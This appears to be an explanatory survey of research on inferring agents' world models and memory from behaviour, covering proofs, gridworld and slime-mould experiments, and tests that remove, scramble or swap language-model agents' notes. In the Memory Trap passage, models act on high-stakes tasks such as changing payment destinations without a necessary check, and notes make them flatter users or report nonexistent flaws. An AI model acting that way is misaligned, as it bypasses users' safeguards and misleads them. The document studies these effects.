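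An imperfect agent's switch gives the median only approximately. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 0.068 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. For any δ below 1, the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about its environment if it meets the standard on long enough goals.

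However, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that only concern the next moment while its choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely each action is to work.

They also tried the method on agents that break their assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the error was lower for agents that could handle deeper goals, falling at about the rate the theorem would predict. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, which also tend to fail on some goals.

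With this theorem, behaviour alone supports a strong conclusion about what information an agent has, but that information concerns general facts about the environment, such as how often the button works. The agent reveals it in its first move, before anything has happened that it could remember, so it must have the information from the start, either from training or from something in its input, such as a manual in the prompt. Richens and colleagues add that they have shown only that the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with one.

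*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops the assumptions that the agent avoids random choices and sees the complete state. For the method to work, an agent that chooses at random must now have a δ below ½, because an agent that flips a fair coin between the two options always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices don't depend on the probabilities. Below that limit, the researcher looks for the point at which the agent switches from favouring "more than r" to favouring "at most r". For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and 100 presses, Cifuentes's upper bound on the error is 0.074.

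Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't need to be competent at so many goals. For agents that don't randomise, it is enough to offer choices between goals such as the door opening r times in a row and the door staying shut s times in a row. A perfect agent's choice shows whether Pʳ or (1 − P)ˢ is larger, so a researcher can narrow down P by varying r and s.

Cifuentes explains why the extension to partial observability is not a result about memory. In an environment where every state looks the same to the agent, it can act at random after its first move. Because there is no time limit, it will eventually press the button often enough, and it may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. It only needs to know which option to commit to at the start. The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true state of the environment. If the goals concern only what the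 agent observes, and everything looks the same, a perfect agent needs no information about the probabilities.

### Betting on what comes next

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version of the recovery theorem for agents that do well only on average, then turns to memory. The argument uses bets on future observations. Let h be the agent's history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. A test consists of a sequence of actions and a possible result, for example "turn left at the fork and find food". Let p be the probability, given h, that the result occurs if the actions take place. The agent bets for or against the result, the actions take place whichever way it bet, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right.

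The margin of a bet is m = |p − ½|, the distance of the probability from a coin flip. The best possible agent always backs the likelier side, so its success rate is ½ + m. Nayebi defines regret as the fraction of this rate that an agent loses. If the agent's own success rate is V, its regret is 1 − V/(½ + m). The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent backs the less likely side with probability w. Its success rate is V = (1 − w)(½ + m) + w(½ − m) = ½ + m − 2mw.
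2. Its regret is therefore 2mw/(½ + m), which equals w × 4m/(1 + 2m).
3. The fraction 4m/(1 + 2m) gets larger as m does. So if the margin is at least γ, regret is at least w × c(γ), where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).
4. Let the agent's memory be M = f(h), some function of the history, and suppose that its bets depend on the history only through M. Take two histories, h and h′, that end in the same observation. For some test, p is at least ½ + γ after h and at most ½ − γ after h′.
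5. If the agent aliases h and h′, it must back the result with the same probability b after both. It is then on the wrong side with probability 1 − b after h and b after h′. The average of these is ½ whatever b is, so the average regret is at least c(γ)/2.
6. Now draw pairs of histories and tests at random. Let q be the probability that the agent aliases the pair and that the test separates it as in step 4. Nayebi calls q the witnessed aliasing mass. Regret is never negative in the remaining cases, so overall regret is at least q × c(γ)/2.

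For example, suppose food is on the left 75% of the time after a red light and 25% of the time after a green one. The margin is 0.25 in both cases, so c(0.25) = 1/1.5 = ⅔. An agent that aliases red and green wins half its bets on the food, while the best possible agent wins three quarters of them, so the aliasing agent's success rate is a third lower than the best possible. If q is 0.3, its regret over all the bets is at least 0.3 × ⅔ ÷ 2 = 0.1. An agent that bets perfectly in all other cases would have a regret of exactly 0.1, so nobody could prove a higher minimum from the same assumptions.

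An observer can also use the bound to limit q from an agent's measured regret. If the regret is only 0.02, then q can be at most 2 × 0.02 ÷ ⅔ = 0.06, so the agent may still alias some of the relevant pairs, but not many. As γ approaches ½, the cue becomes perfectly reliable and the minimum regret on an aliased pair approaches ½, the same as for the guessing agent in the original corridor.

To apply this, the observer must know the true probabilities, or at least the best achievable success rate. The bets must also include results that are likely after one history and unlikely after the other. If food were on the left 95% of the time whatever the light showed, an agent that always bet on food would have no regret even without a memory.

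#### Perfect bets that hide the odds

Low regret shows that an agent knows which side of a bet to take, but the agent may know nothing more. Nayebi proves this with two environments. In each, the agent first sees a blank screen, which then shows 0 forever with probability r or 1 forever with probability 1 − r, regardless of what the agent does. For example, r could be 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in the other.

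Any test in these environments depends only on whether the result includes endless 0s, endless 1s, both or neither. Since 0s are more likely than 1s in both environments, the best strategy is to bet on every result that includes endless 0s and against every result that doesn't. This strategy is perfect whether r is 0.6 or 0.9. An observer could therefore offer a perfect agent every possible bet of this kind without learning which environment the agent was in, and the agent wouldn't need to know either.

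The observer can learn more by instead letting the agent choose between succeeding if the result occurs and taking a lottery ticket that wins with a stated probability λ. A perfect agent takes the ticket only if λ is at least as high as the probability of the result. Suppose the observer offers ten tickets, with probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. When the result in question is endless 0s, a perfect agent prefers it to six of the tickets if r is 0.6, and to nine of them if r is 0.9. The fraction of tickets the agent turns down is an estimate of r.

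With K evenly spaced tickets and an average regret of δ, Nayebi proves that the average squared error of such estimates is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). For a perfect agent and ten tickets, no estimate is off by more than 0.05. With one ticket, the bound allows an error of ½, so it is useless. Harder questions can therefore force an agent to have more detailed information, even if it already answered the easier ones perfectly.

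### Different conditions at the same place

Nayebi's agent bets on the future without affecting it. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a related result for agents whose actions have lasting consequences. Their agent faces one of several conditions and isn't told which. In ForkWorld, the test environment they built, for example, the controls for up and down may be normal or swapped.

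The theorem concerns two conditions, A and B, and makes two assumptions about a place that the agent reaches in both. First, any agent that performs close enough to the best possible must reach the place with probability at least ρ at some time t, which may differ between A and B. Second, each action that is good there in A is bad in B, and each good action is worth at least g more than any bad one. The second assumption is needed because if one action worked acceptably in both conditions, the agent could take it without knowing which condition it was in.

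Suppose the agent's total expected reward is within ε of the best possible in both conditions. Let β be the discount factor, so a reward t steps away is worth βᵗ times as much as an immediate one. If the agent takes a bad action at this place with probability b, it could gain at least ρ × βᵗ × g × b by switching to a good one. It can't gain more than ε, so b is at most η = ε/(ρβᵗg). The agent therefore takes one of the actions that are good in A with probability at least 1 − η_A in condition A, and at most η_B in condition B, where those actions are bad.

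The agent is in the same place with the same goal, so only its memory can account for this difference. Yamin and colleagues compare the distributions of memory states in A and B by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of memory states. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The theorem is that this distance is at least 1 − η_A − η_B, or zero if that number is negative.

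Suppose the agent reaches the fork with a probability of at least 0.9, after 10 steps in condition A and 20 steps in condition B. Let β be 0.99, g be 0.5 and ε be 0.05. Then:

- η_A = 0.05/(0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ × 0.5) ≈ 0.123
- η_B = 0.05/(0.9 × 0.99²⁰ × 0.5) ≈ 0.136
- the distance between the memory distributions is at least 1 − 0.123 − 0.136 ≈ 0.74.

If the two conditions were equally likely, someone who knew both distributions and saw only the agent's memory state could therefore guess the condition correctly at least 87% of the time. If ε were 0.2 instead, η_A and η_B would add up to more than 1, and the theorem would give no guarantee.

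The best possible reward in this theorem is what an agent could get if it already knew the condition, so the assumption of near-optimal performance is quite demanding. An agent that reaches the fork with no chance to test its controls can't have different memory distributions in A and B, so it can't come close enough to the best possible reward for the theorem to apply. The theorem is useful where clues arrive in time, or where the agent can get them without losing much reward.

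Yamin and colleagues also prove that a researcher could approximately reconstruct the environment's local transition probabilities from an agent's memory. This proof assumes that the memory already contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a range of extra goals that test what happens one step ahead. Good performance on the original tasks doesn't guarantee this.

### What counts as memory in these proofs

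Nayebi defines memory as any function of the history through which the agent's policy acts, as do Yamin and colleagues. The definition is deliberately broad so that the proofs cover every kind of agent. But it also means "memory" needn't be an object inside the agent. The function could return the history unchanged, so an agent that rereads a complete log of its experience before each action would have a memory in this sense.

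How much an observer can conclude therefore depends on what else they know about the agent. If a recurrent network has low regret at a fork that looks the same after red and after green, the state it carries must usually differ between the two cases. An observer can infer this without inspecting the network's internals or training a probe, and it is roughly the strongest conclusion about internal state that behaviour can support.

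A transformer could achieve the same low regret by looking up the colour in its context window, and its policy would still depend on the colour, as the proofs require. A transformer has the same policy with or without its key-value cache, so no theorem about the policy can show whether the model retained the information or recomputed it.

Whether the proofs apply to a language model also depends on what we count as its observation. Both proofs compare histories that look the same at the moment of action. If the observation is the whole transcript, conversations with different wording never look the same, so the proofs don't apply to them. If the observation is only the latest message, the proofs apply, but they show only that the model's answer depends on earlier messages, which it receives again anyway.

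The proofs also leave the format of a memory open. Nayebi shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets and neither stores more distinctions than it needs, their memories must match up to a relabelling, meaning that each state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other. But the relabelling can be arbitrarily complicated. One network might represent the colour of the light with a single number that is high for red and low for green, while another might spread it across a thousand numbers in a pattern that a simple probe would miss. An agent can also store far more than it needs. In the corridor with many lights, one agent might keep only a count that restarts after every third red light and another might keep the full sequence of colours, yet both would make the same turns at the fork.

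For the same reason, good performance is no evidence about distinctions that the tasks never test, a limit that Nayebi states explicitly. The agent at the fork doesn't need to remember how bright the light was, and its score would be the same if it did. Tasks can also fail to test a distinction that they seem to be about. If one history makes food on the left 60% likely and another makes it 90% likely, an agent can treat the two histories alike without losing anything on simple bets about the food. Similarly, a chat model that says it has thought of a number can give a perfect answer without having chosen the number in advance, if any number would be acceptable.

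The proofs also don't apply if external memory, such as the mirror or a visible trail on the floor, makes the two histories look different when the agent acts. A closed notebook is harder to classify, because the two histories look the same until the agent opens it. If the agent may read the notebook before it bets, its bets will depend on what it wrote there, and the notebook counts as part of the memory M despite being outside the agent. An observer therefore has to rule out external memory before concluding from low regret that an agent stores the past internally.

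## Experiments in which the environment does the remembering

A notebook, a trail or a marked route can let a simple agent do well at a task that seems to need a good memory. Martin and colleagues study this in reinforcement learning. They prove a simple theorem about observations that reveal the past, then try to measure how much smaller an agent can be when its surroundings contain a useful record, though it is unclear whether these experiments measure memory.

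### What a folded page makes redundant

An artifact, by definition, has to make the earlier observation certain. The folded page is an artifact of the unfolded one, but it would not be if some pages came folded from the printer.

According to the Artifact Reduction Theorem, a history that contains an artifact can lose one observation and still be just as useful for predicting what comes next. Let H be a history that includes both the fold and the earlier sight of the unfolded page, and let H′ be the same history with that earlier sight deleted. If O is the next observation and I is mutual information, the theorem is that I(O; H) = I(O; H′). The proof has two steps:

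1. By the chain rule for mutual information, I(O; H) equals I(O; H′) plus whatever the deleted observation adds for someone who already has H′.
2. H′ still contains the fold, from which the deleted observation follows with certainty. It therefore adds nothing, and the extra term is zero.

A history with several artifacts can omit one observation per artifact, as long as the artifacts point to different observations. The proof requires each artifact to determine what the agent saw at a particular step. In Martin and colleagues' model of the reader, a fold at step 5 means that the page was unfolded at step 2, so a log of the first five steps can omit its second entry. An ordinary fold doesn't reveal when the page was unfolded, so it wouldn't always let someone fill in a missing entry.

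### Comparing agents with and without a path

The theorem covers the information in a history but not how large an agent must be to act well. To study this, Martin and colleagues compare agents that have the same design but differ in capacity, the number of parameters they can learn. Some agents learn in a world with a visible artifact and others in a copy without it. If a smaller agent with the artifact earns at least as much reward as a larger agent without it, they conclude that the smaller agent has externalised memory. The difference in capacity is an upper limit on how much memory it has externalised. Their definition in a May 2026 talk also requires that no agent of the same or smaller capacity does as well without the artifact.

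The world is a grid of 13 by 13 cells, each with its own faint black-and-white noise pattern of 8 by 8 pixels. The agent looks for a goal at an unknown location, earns 1 for reaching it and nothing otherwise, and then returns to the start. Linear Q-learning agents estimate the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels they see, with between 16 and 576 weights per action. Deep Q-network (DQN) agents estimate it with a small neural network of two or three layers. Both kinds choose using only their current view and what they have learned. Martin and colleagues ran every combination with 30 random seeds, and the linear agents earned the following average total rewards:

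| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path | Random path | Landmarks | Agent's own trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 146 | 193 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 3,900 | 2,368 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 8,292 | 7,657 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 8,102 | 7,475 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 9,005 | 8,509 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path in view, an agent with 16 weights per action earned more than three times as much reward as an agent with 64 weights per action and no path. By the test, it had externalised up to 48 weights per action. Other markings helped less reliably. A path eight steps longer than necessary met the criterion in three cases for linear agents and two for DQN agents. A misleading path that veered away from the goal met it in two cases for linear agents and none for DQN agents, a random path in two and one, and a set of geometric landmarks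 in one and two.

In the last experiment, the agent left a gradually fading trail as it moved. It received no reward for leaving or following the trail, but the trail improved as the agent did. DQN agents couldn't learn in this changing environment, so the experiment used only linear agents. The trail met the criterion at one capacity, 256 weights.

That success depends on an oddity in the control runs, where agents with 400 weights did worse than agents with 256. The agent with a trail and 256 weights beat the 400-weight control by 1,165 (about 2.6 standard errors), but it beat the control of its own size by only 757 (1.4 standard errors). The landmarks' single success with linear agents came from the same comparison. Average reward was higher with the trail at all five capacities, so the trail probably helped, but there is much less evidence that it let a smaller agent perform as well as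 a larger one. In the talk, Martin and colleagues say only that the trail "approximately" satisfies their definition.

### What the saved weights were for

For the linear agents, capacity and field of view change together, because each weight reads one pixel. An agent with 576 weights sees its own cell and all eight neighbours, while an agent with 16 weights sees only the middle quarter of its own cell. About 10% of the pixels in the noise patterns are black, so roughly 30 of the 169 cells should look completely white to the smallest agent, and it can't tell them apart. Its low score without a path may result from how little it sees. When there is a path in the same small window, the agent can use it to tell which way to go, and Martin and colleagues note that a few horizontal and vertical pixels are enough to pick a good action.

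The DQN agents don't have this problem, since they all see the full view whatever their size. The effect also looks smaller for them. A network with three layers of 16 units earned 4,313 on average with the shortest path, while one with three layers of 32 units earned 4,179 without it.

Landmarks and random paths might help because they make places easier to distinguish. Martin and colleagues take these results as evidence that agents don't merely follow paths, since a random path isn't worth following. That seems right, but the results don't show that the markings recorded anything. A walker can recognise a street by its church without using the church as a record of earlier walks. Researchers could test whether distinctiveness is enough to explain the gain by giving every cell a bolder pattern unrelated to any route. It would be enough if agents gained as much from those patterns as from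 the landmarks.

Under the strict definition, the control world also contains artifacts. Every run begins in the same cell, and each cell has its own pattern, so an agent with a full view that sees any other cell can be certain it has already seen the starting cell. The experiments therefore compare worlds with more and less helpful markings, and the theorem doesn't predict which markings will help.

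Another objection is that the agent never wrote the fixed paths. Otto, in the extended-mind example, wrote the museum's address in his own notebook, but the shortest path was on the floor before the agent had done anything to record. Martin and colleagues reply that the fixed paths produced the effect anyway, which suggests to them that reading is more fundamental than writing when an agent learns to navigate. They add that such a path could have come from another agent. The path would then record that other agent's past, and following it would help much as road signs help a driver.

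The talk also uses "memory" in an unusual sense ("When we say memory, we mean capacity"), on the grounds that an agent's weights encode its experience. This is reasonable, but it concerns what training leaves in the weights. None of these agents carries a state from one step to the next, so the experiments can't show that the environment replaced such a state.

The argument for externalised memory also assumes that reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, so that whatever the agent lacks must be in the environment. But a visible path can make the task easier without storing any of the agent's memory, just as larger type helps a short-sighted reader without storing any of the reader's memory.

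The results still matter to anyone who infers stored knowledge from good performance. The agent with 16 weights reached the goal reliably, but much of the information it needed was on the floor of the grid. Someone who saw only its score might conclude that it had learned the grid's layout.

### Trails that agents make themselves

An older biological experiment avoids several of these problems. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with no brain, and it leaves a mat of slime wherever it goes. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments* (2012), Reid, Latty and colleagues first gave it a choice between two arms of a maze with identical food at the ends. When only one arm had slime on it, 39 of 40 slime moulds chose the clean arm, but they showed no preference when both did.

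Reid and colleagues then placed sugar behind a U-shaped barrier. The sugar spreads through the gel and draws the slime mould into the U, and avoiding places it has already tried helps it get out. On clean gel, 96% of 24 slime moulds reached the sugar within 120 hours. On gel already coated with slime, which hid each slime mould's own trail, only 33% of 24 did, and they spent almost ten times as long going back over their own tracks. To check whether the coating had made the sugar harder to sense, Reid and colleagues repeated the test without the barrier. The coating made no detectable difference to how quickly the slime moulds arrived, and only one in each group failed to reach the sugar.

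In this experiment the slime mould makes the record itself by leaving a trail, and the researchers hide the trail without making the rest of the task harder. This shows how much the slime mould relies on the trail to escape the trap, but the organism may also store other information internally. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* describes how the tubes of the slime mould's body thicken near food, which preserves information about where the food was.

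Biologists call it stigmergy when traces of past activity guide later activity. The zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term in 1959 to explain how termites coordinate their work, and ants' chemical trails are the standard example. A group can learn this way even if its members retain nothing. *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025) models worms that choose between patches of food and leave chemical marks, which make later worms more likely to choose the same patch. The probability of choosing each patch changes as it would in a standard model of learning from reward, although no worm needs to remember how its earlier choices turned out.

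A simulation in *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Khushiyant, 2025) seems to point the other way. Agents searched a grid for food and scored 1,564 on average with a personal memory and no traces, 910 with traces and no memory, and 927 with neither. Khushiyant concludes that traces are useless without a memory to interpret them. However, Khushiyant wrote the agents' rules by hand, and one of the main ways those rules use traces is to strengthen entries in personal memory, which agents without a memory could not do. Without a memory, agents following the rules also did worse than agents that moved at random, which scored 1,117.

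An agent that learns its own rule may need to leave only a very simple trace in its environment. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) describes a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point but can't see whether it is loaded. Halfway along, the outward and return journeys look the same. The paper adds a single bit that the cart can see, set and clear. If the cart sets the bit at the unloading point and clears it at the loading point, it only has to drive right while the bit is set and left while it is clear. This rule uses only the current observation, which includes the bit. People do the same when they leave a book by the door so as not to forget it.

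Peshkin and colleagues call the bit external memory but also describe it as one of the agent's two components. Either way, an observer can check that the bit holds the information by changing it and watching where the cart goes.

### Taking away a language model's notes

Language-model agents leave records in text. Their software may save whole transcripts, store notes that the model writes, or search a database and insert the results into the transcript, which is known as retrieval. The weights usually stay fixed between sessions, and a new session starts without the old activations, so it is unusually easy to test whether a record affects the agent's behaviour.

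Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, built tasks in which a user mentions a fact, such as an agreed refund, in one session and the agent needs it in a later one. An automatic check confirms that the fact appears neither in the later session's inputs nor in the initial state of the database. Without a record of earlier sessions, the agents failed all of these tasks. They succeeded on 83% to 100% of similar tasks that didn't depend on earlier sessions, so the failures weren't due to a general lack of skill. With a record, they succeeded on 55% to 100% of the easiest dependent tasks.

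In early trial runs, information also persisted in the database. Some agents issued the refund as soon as the user mentioned it, although the user had told them to wait. The database already showed the refund when the later session began, so these agents appeared to have remembered the request. Mishra and Mishra now count a success only if the required change happens during the later session.

Experiments can't always rule out every other source so completely. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests models on questions about an agent's past experience with modified versions of well-known web software. The best model still answered 14.1% of the questions correctly with no record of that experience. To measure how much a record contributes, researchers should subtract a baseline like this one from the score with the record.

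A record can also be in the transcript without affecting what the agent does. In one set of Mishra and Mishra's tasks, a fact changed between sessions and the agent needed the latest version. Retrieval supplied the right value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Older values often appeared alongside the new one with no sign of which was current. Systems that overwrote old facts succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, compared with 35% to 70% for retrieval.

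Removing an agent's notes can change its behaviour as well as its success rate. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models do minor coding tasks for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation. The models wrote notes about this, one of which ended "Just proceed." In fresh sessions, the same models then faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company sends its payments. Without a note, they acted without a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Deleting the note would restore the models' caution, but an observer who saw only the later sessions might think that training had made them reckless.

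When an agent keeps several kinds of records, researchers can remove one kind at a time. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) does this with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, working on long tasks with a system of files. Completion scores fell when the agents lost their stored images, the index to their files, the procedures they had written for themselves, or the process that consolidated old records.

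### Scrambling the contents

If an agent performs worse without a record, it may have needed the information in it, or it may have benefited from having any text there. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in agents that store two kinds of experience. Raw experience is a step-by-step log of an earlier success, and condensed experience is a general lesson drawn from such logs. They emptied the records but kept the headings, shuffled the steps in the logs, corrupted the lessons, and replaced records with irrelevant ones.

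On most tasks, the agents performed much worse when Zhao and colleagues emptied the logs or replaced them with logs of unrelated tasks, but changing the lessons usually made little difference. In ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons, removing them lowered success on all four kinds of web task, but replacing them with strings such as "%$#&" had almost no effect. The removal test alone would have suggested that the agent was using the lessons' content.

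Some tasks gave the agents little reason to use either kind of record. On one set of 100 questions that required combining several facts, an agent built on the open model Qwen3-32B scored 62 with its records intact and between 63 and 65 with each kind of damage to them. Zhao and colleagues think the model already knew enough from training. If so, a good score would be evidence about its weights and not its records.

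Unchanged scores don't prove that an agent ignored a lesson, because it can succeed or fail in different ways. Zhao and colleagues also looked at cases where an agent succeeded without the lessons and failed with them. In some of these, the agent had followed a lesson's outdated assumption about how a web page worked, so it must have been using the lesson's content. A better test would compare the agent's individual actions as well as its final scores.

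Liang and colleagues found that the content of models' notes about users strongly affected the models' judgements. After conversations in which users asked for kindness, Claude models wrote notes that made them more favourable to the user's work. On pairs of poems where the user had supposedly written the weaker one, Sonnet 4.6 went from preferring the user's poem 21% of the time to 55%. Notes about users who had suffered from uncritical feedback made the models less favourable. Opus 4.7 went from reporting nonexistent flaws in about 1% of sound arguments to about 60%. Because the two kinds of notes had opposite effects, the mere presence of a note can't explain the results.

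The contrast with ReasoningBank probably comes from what the notes contain. General advice about using websites may add little to what a model has learned in training, but the weights don't contain a particular user's wishes or the amount of an agreed refund.

### Swapping records between agents

A swap gives one agent another agent's record. Unlike a scrambled record, the swapped record is coherent and allows a definite prediction. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran sequences of related tasks, such as buying compatible products within a budget, and changed the model partway through. The new model received its predecessor's complete history, including written reasoning.

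The experiment tested whether the new model picked up the old model's habits by comparing three averages for features such as search query length. Let v_Y be the new model's average with its own history, v_X the old model's average with its own history, and v_X→Y the new model's average with the old model's history. The shift, (v_X→Y − v_Y)/(v_X − v_Y), is 0 if the new model keeps its own habits and 1 if it matches the old model. For example, if the new model averages 4 words per query with its own history, the old model averages 10, and the new model averages 8.5 with the old model's history, the shift is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

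Many of these shifts were large. When a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters inherited the history of one with 27 billion, it adopted the larger model's more detailed queries, and its score on the remaining shopping tasks rose by about 35 percentage points. When the larger model inherited the smaller one's history, it checked its work less often. Across all the swaps, the change in the new model's performance correlated closely with the gap between the two models (r = 0.93). The correlation was almost as strong (r = 0.91) when Choi and colleagues compared only histories with the same pattern of earlier successes and failures.

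An agent's skill in a long session may therefore come partly from its transcript. Summarising the history before handing it over weakened the effect. On average across three kinds of task, the smaller Qwen model completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks with the larger model's full history and 14.7% with a summary. But a summary removes useful facts as well as examples of good habits, and the new model also took over the previous model's purchases and plans, so the swap can't show exactly how much the habits contributed.

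To isolate the record more tightly, Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, wrote 48 artificial histories whose answers were random codes that a model couldn't know from training. They had two small models, Llama and Qwen, take notes on them. Each model then answered questions from its own notes and from the other's. Before the main tests, they checked that scores fell when they removed the notes, recovered when they supplied the right evidence, and declined as they corrupted the notes. These checks exposed four bugs.

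Swapping the notes raised accuracy by 9.9 points in one direction and lowered it by 13.3 in the other. The difference probably reflects how much of the necessary evidence each model wrote down, since in a preliminary check Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of it and Llama's only 64.5%. When both models instead stored facts in a fixed format of subject, relation and value, swapping made practically no difference. Goyal and Ray traced about 80% of the errors made with notes to information lost when the model wrote them, which even a more capable reader could not have recovered from the notes.

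Swaps can also show that a record contributes little. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gave coding agents memories from other models and found that they did better than with none, though an agent's own memories worked best. With memories from DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini's average success rate rose only from 51.5% to 51.8%, so nearly all of its success came from something other than those memories.

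### Combining the three controls

Suppose the agent in the corridor sees a red light, writes "red" in a notebook, and later turns left at the fork. A researcher can remove the page, replace the word with meaningless letters of the same length, or swap in a page from an agent that saw a green light. The expected results depend on where the agent keeps the information:

| Where the colour is | Page removed | Page scrambled | Page says "green" |
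|---|---|---|---|
| Only inside the agent | Left | Left | Left |
| Only in the notebook | A guess | A guess | Right |
| In both, and the agent trusts the notebook | Left | Left | Right |

If the colour is stored in both the notebook and the agent's internal state, removal and scrambling can make the notebook look irrelevant, because the agent uses its internal copy instead. Only the swap shows that the agent had been following the notebook. But if the agent gives priority to its internal copy, it turns left in all three tests, and a researcher can't tell whether it would have used the notebook if it had forgotten the colour.

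For language-model agents, these tests need no access to activations or weights. The memories are text that is easy to read and edit, so testing them is much simpler than altering a network. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same approach while an agent is working. Its method checks whether each retrieved memory improves the answer and rejects those with harmful or unstable effects.

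The researcher has to start each test in a fresh session, because an old transcript or cache could still contain the colour. The researcher should also reset databases, files and anything else the agent may have changed to the same starting state. Otherwise the agent can infer what the missing page said from a completed refund or a half-full shopping basket.

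## Tests of whether a chat model has made the hidden choice it reports

A chat model asked to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret will usually reply that it has one in mind. A person who gives that reply normally has a particular number and sticks to it. No number appears in the model's transcript, so researchers have no record to remove, scramble or swap. They have instead looked for patterns of answers that a player with a fixed number would have to produce, but players without one can produce many of the same patterns.

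### Adding up the probabilities of "yes"

Huang and colleagues start with an honest player who picks a number x from 1 to 10 in each game. Suppose an observer plays ten separate games and asks "Is it 1?" in the first, "Is it 2?" in the second, and so on. The player says yes to "Is it i?" exactly when x = i, so the probability of a yes is P(x = i). These ten probabilities add up to 1 because the player always picks exactly one of the ten numbers.

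The player can favour some numbers over others. If they pick 7 half the time, they say yes to 7 half the time, and the probabilities of a yes to the other nine numbers add up to ½. All ten probabilities sum to 1 as long as the player answers honestly and the choice doesn't depend on which question comes next.

Huang and colleagues put each question to 17 models 200 times. For 11 of the models, the sum was within 0.05 of zero, so they denied almost every number. A model could reach this result by judging each question separately, because any single guess is probably wrong. A sum near zero is strong evidence that a model is not answering honestly about a fixed number, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have a number and lie about it.

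Two models had sums close to 1, Llama 3.1 8B (0.980) and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085). But GPT-4o's sum came mostly from saying yes to 7 in 60.5% of games and to 6 in 20%. With other ranges, its sum was 2.18 for numbers up to 3, 2.025 for numbers up to 9, and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. A player with a fixed number would have a sum of 1 for every range, so GPT-4o's result for numbers up to 10 looks like a coincidence.

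People also favour 7 when they pick a number. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) traces part of the models' habit to instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It calculates each model's exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. In all 15 pairs of models that gave usable answers, the tuned version chose less evenly than the untuned version. Training therefore leaves a bias towards 7 in the weights before the game begins.

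A sum of exactly 1 doesn't require a stored choice either. If a model says yes with probability 0.1 whatever the number, its ten probabilities add up to 1. But if a tester copies one of its conversations ten times and asks about a different number in each copy, the model will affirm exactly one number only 39% of the time (10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹), none 35% of the time, and two or more 26% of the time. A player with a fixed number would affirm exactly one every time. The sum-to-one test doesn't detect this difference because it averages over separate games.

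All 17 models date from April 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The test's logic still holds, and anyone with access to a newer model can repeat the test.

### Games that also test other skills

Huang and colleagues' Yes-No game lasts longer. The model says it has thought of an object, then answers up to 250 questions comparing that object with others, such as whether it is heavier than an elephant. The model fails a trial once no object on the researchers' list fits all its answers. GPT-4o-mini failed all 200 of its trials, after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o failed 173.

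Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions mainly to the lack of a stored object. However, when they told GPT-4o its object at every question and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on, it still failed 145 of 200 trials. Most of GPT-4o's failures in the original game could therefore have come from poor comparisons, and a model with a perfect memory might have failed nearly as often.

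In a third test, based on a magician's routine, the model thinks of four numbers and follows instructions to repeat, move and discard them. Partway through, it sets one number aside. If the steps are followed correctly, the last number left always matches the one set aside, so a trial succeeds if the model names the same number for both. Without written reasoning, the best model succeeded in 39 of 150 trials. Among models that reason in text before answering, o3-mini succeeded in 145 and DeepSeek-R1 in all 150.

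Even a perfect score here is weak evidence that the model chose any numbers at the start. A reasoning model can invent four numbers after the final question arrives, write them down and work through the whole routine. A model can also pass by saying "seven" twice, and about two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved 7.

### Forking the conversation

A researcher can learn more by copying a conversation at one moment and continuing each copy differently. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) describes a classroom activity that does this with the game 20 Questions. From the same history, the model can name a lamp as its secret object in one continuation and a car in another. Teachers who saw this assumed that the model had chosen an object at the beginning and asked how it had done so.

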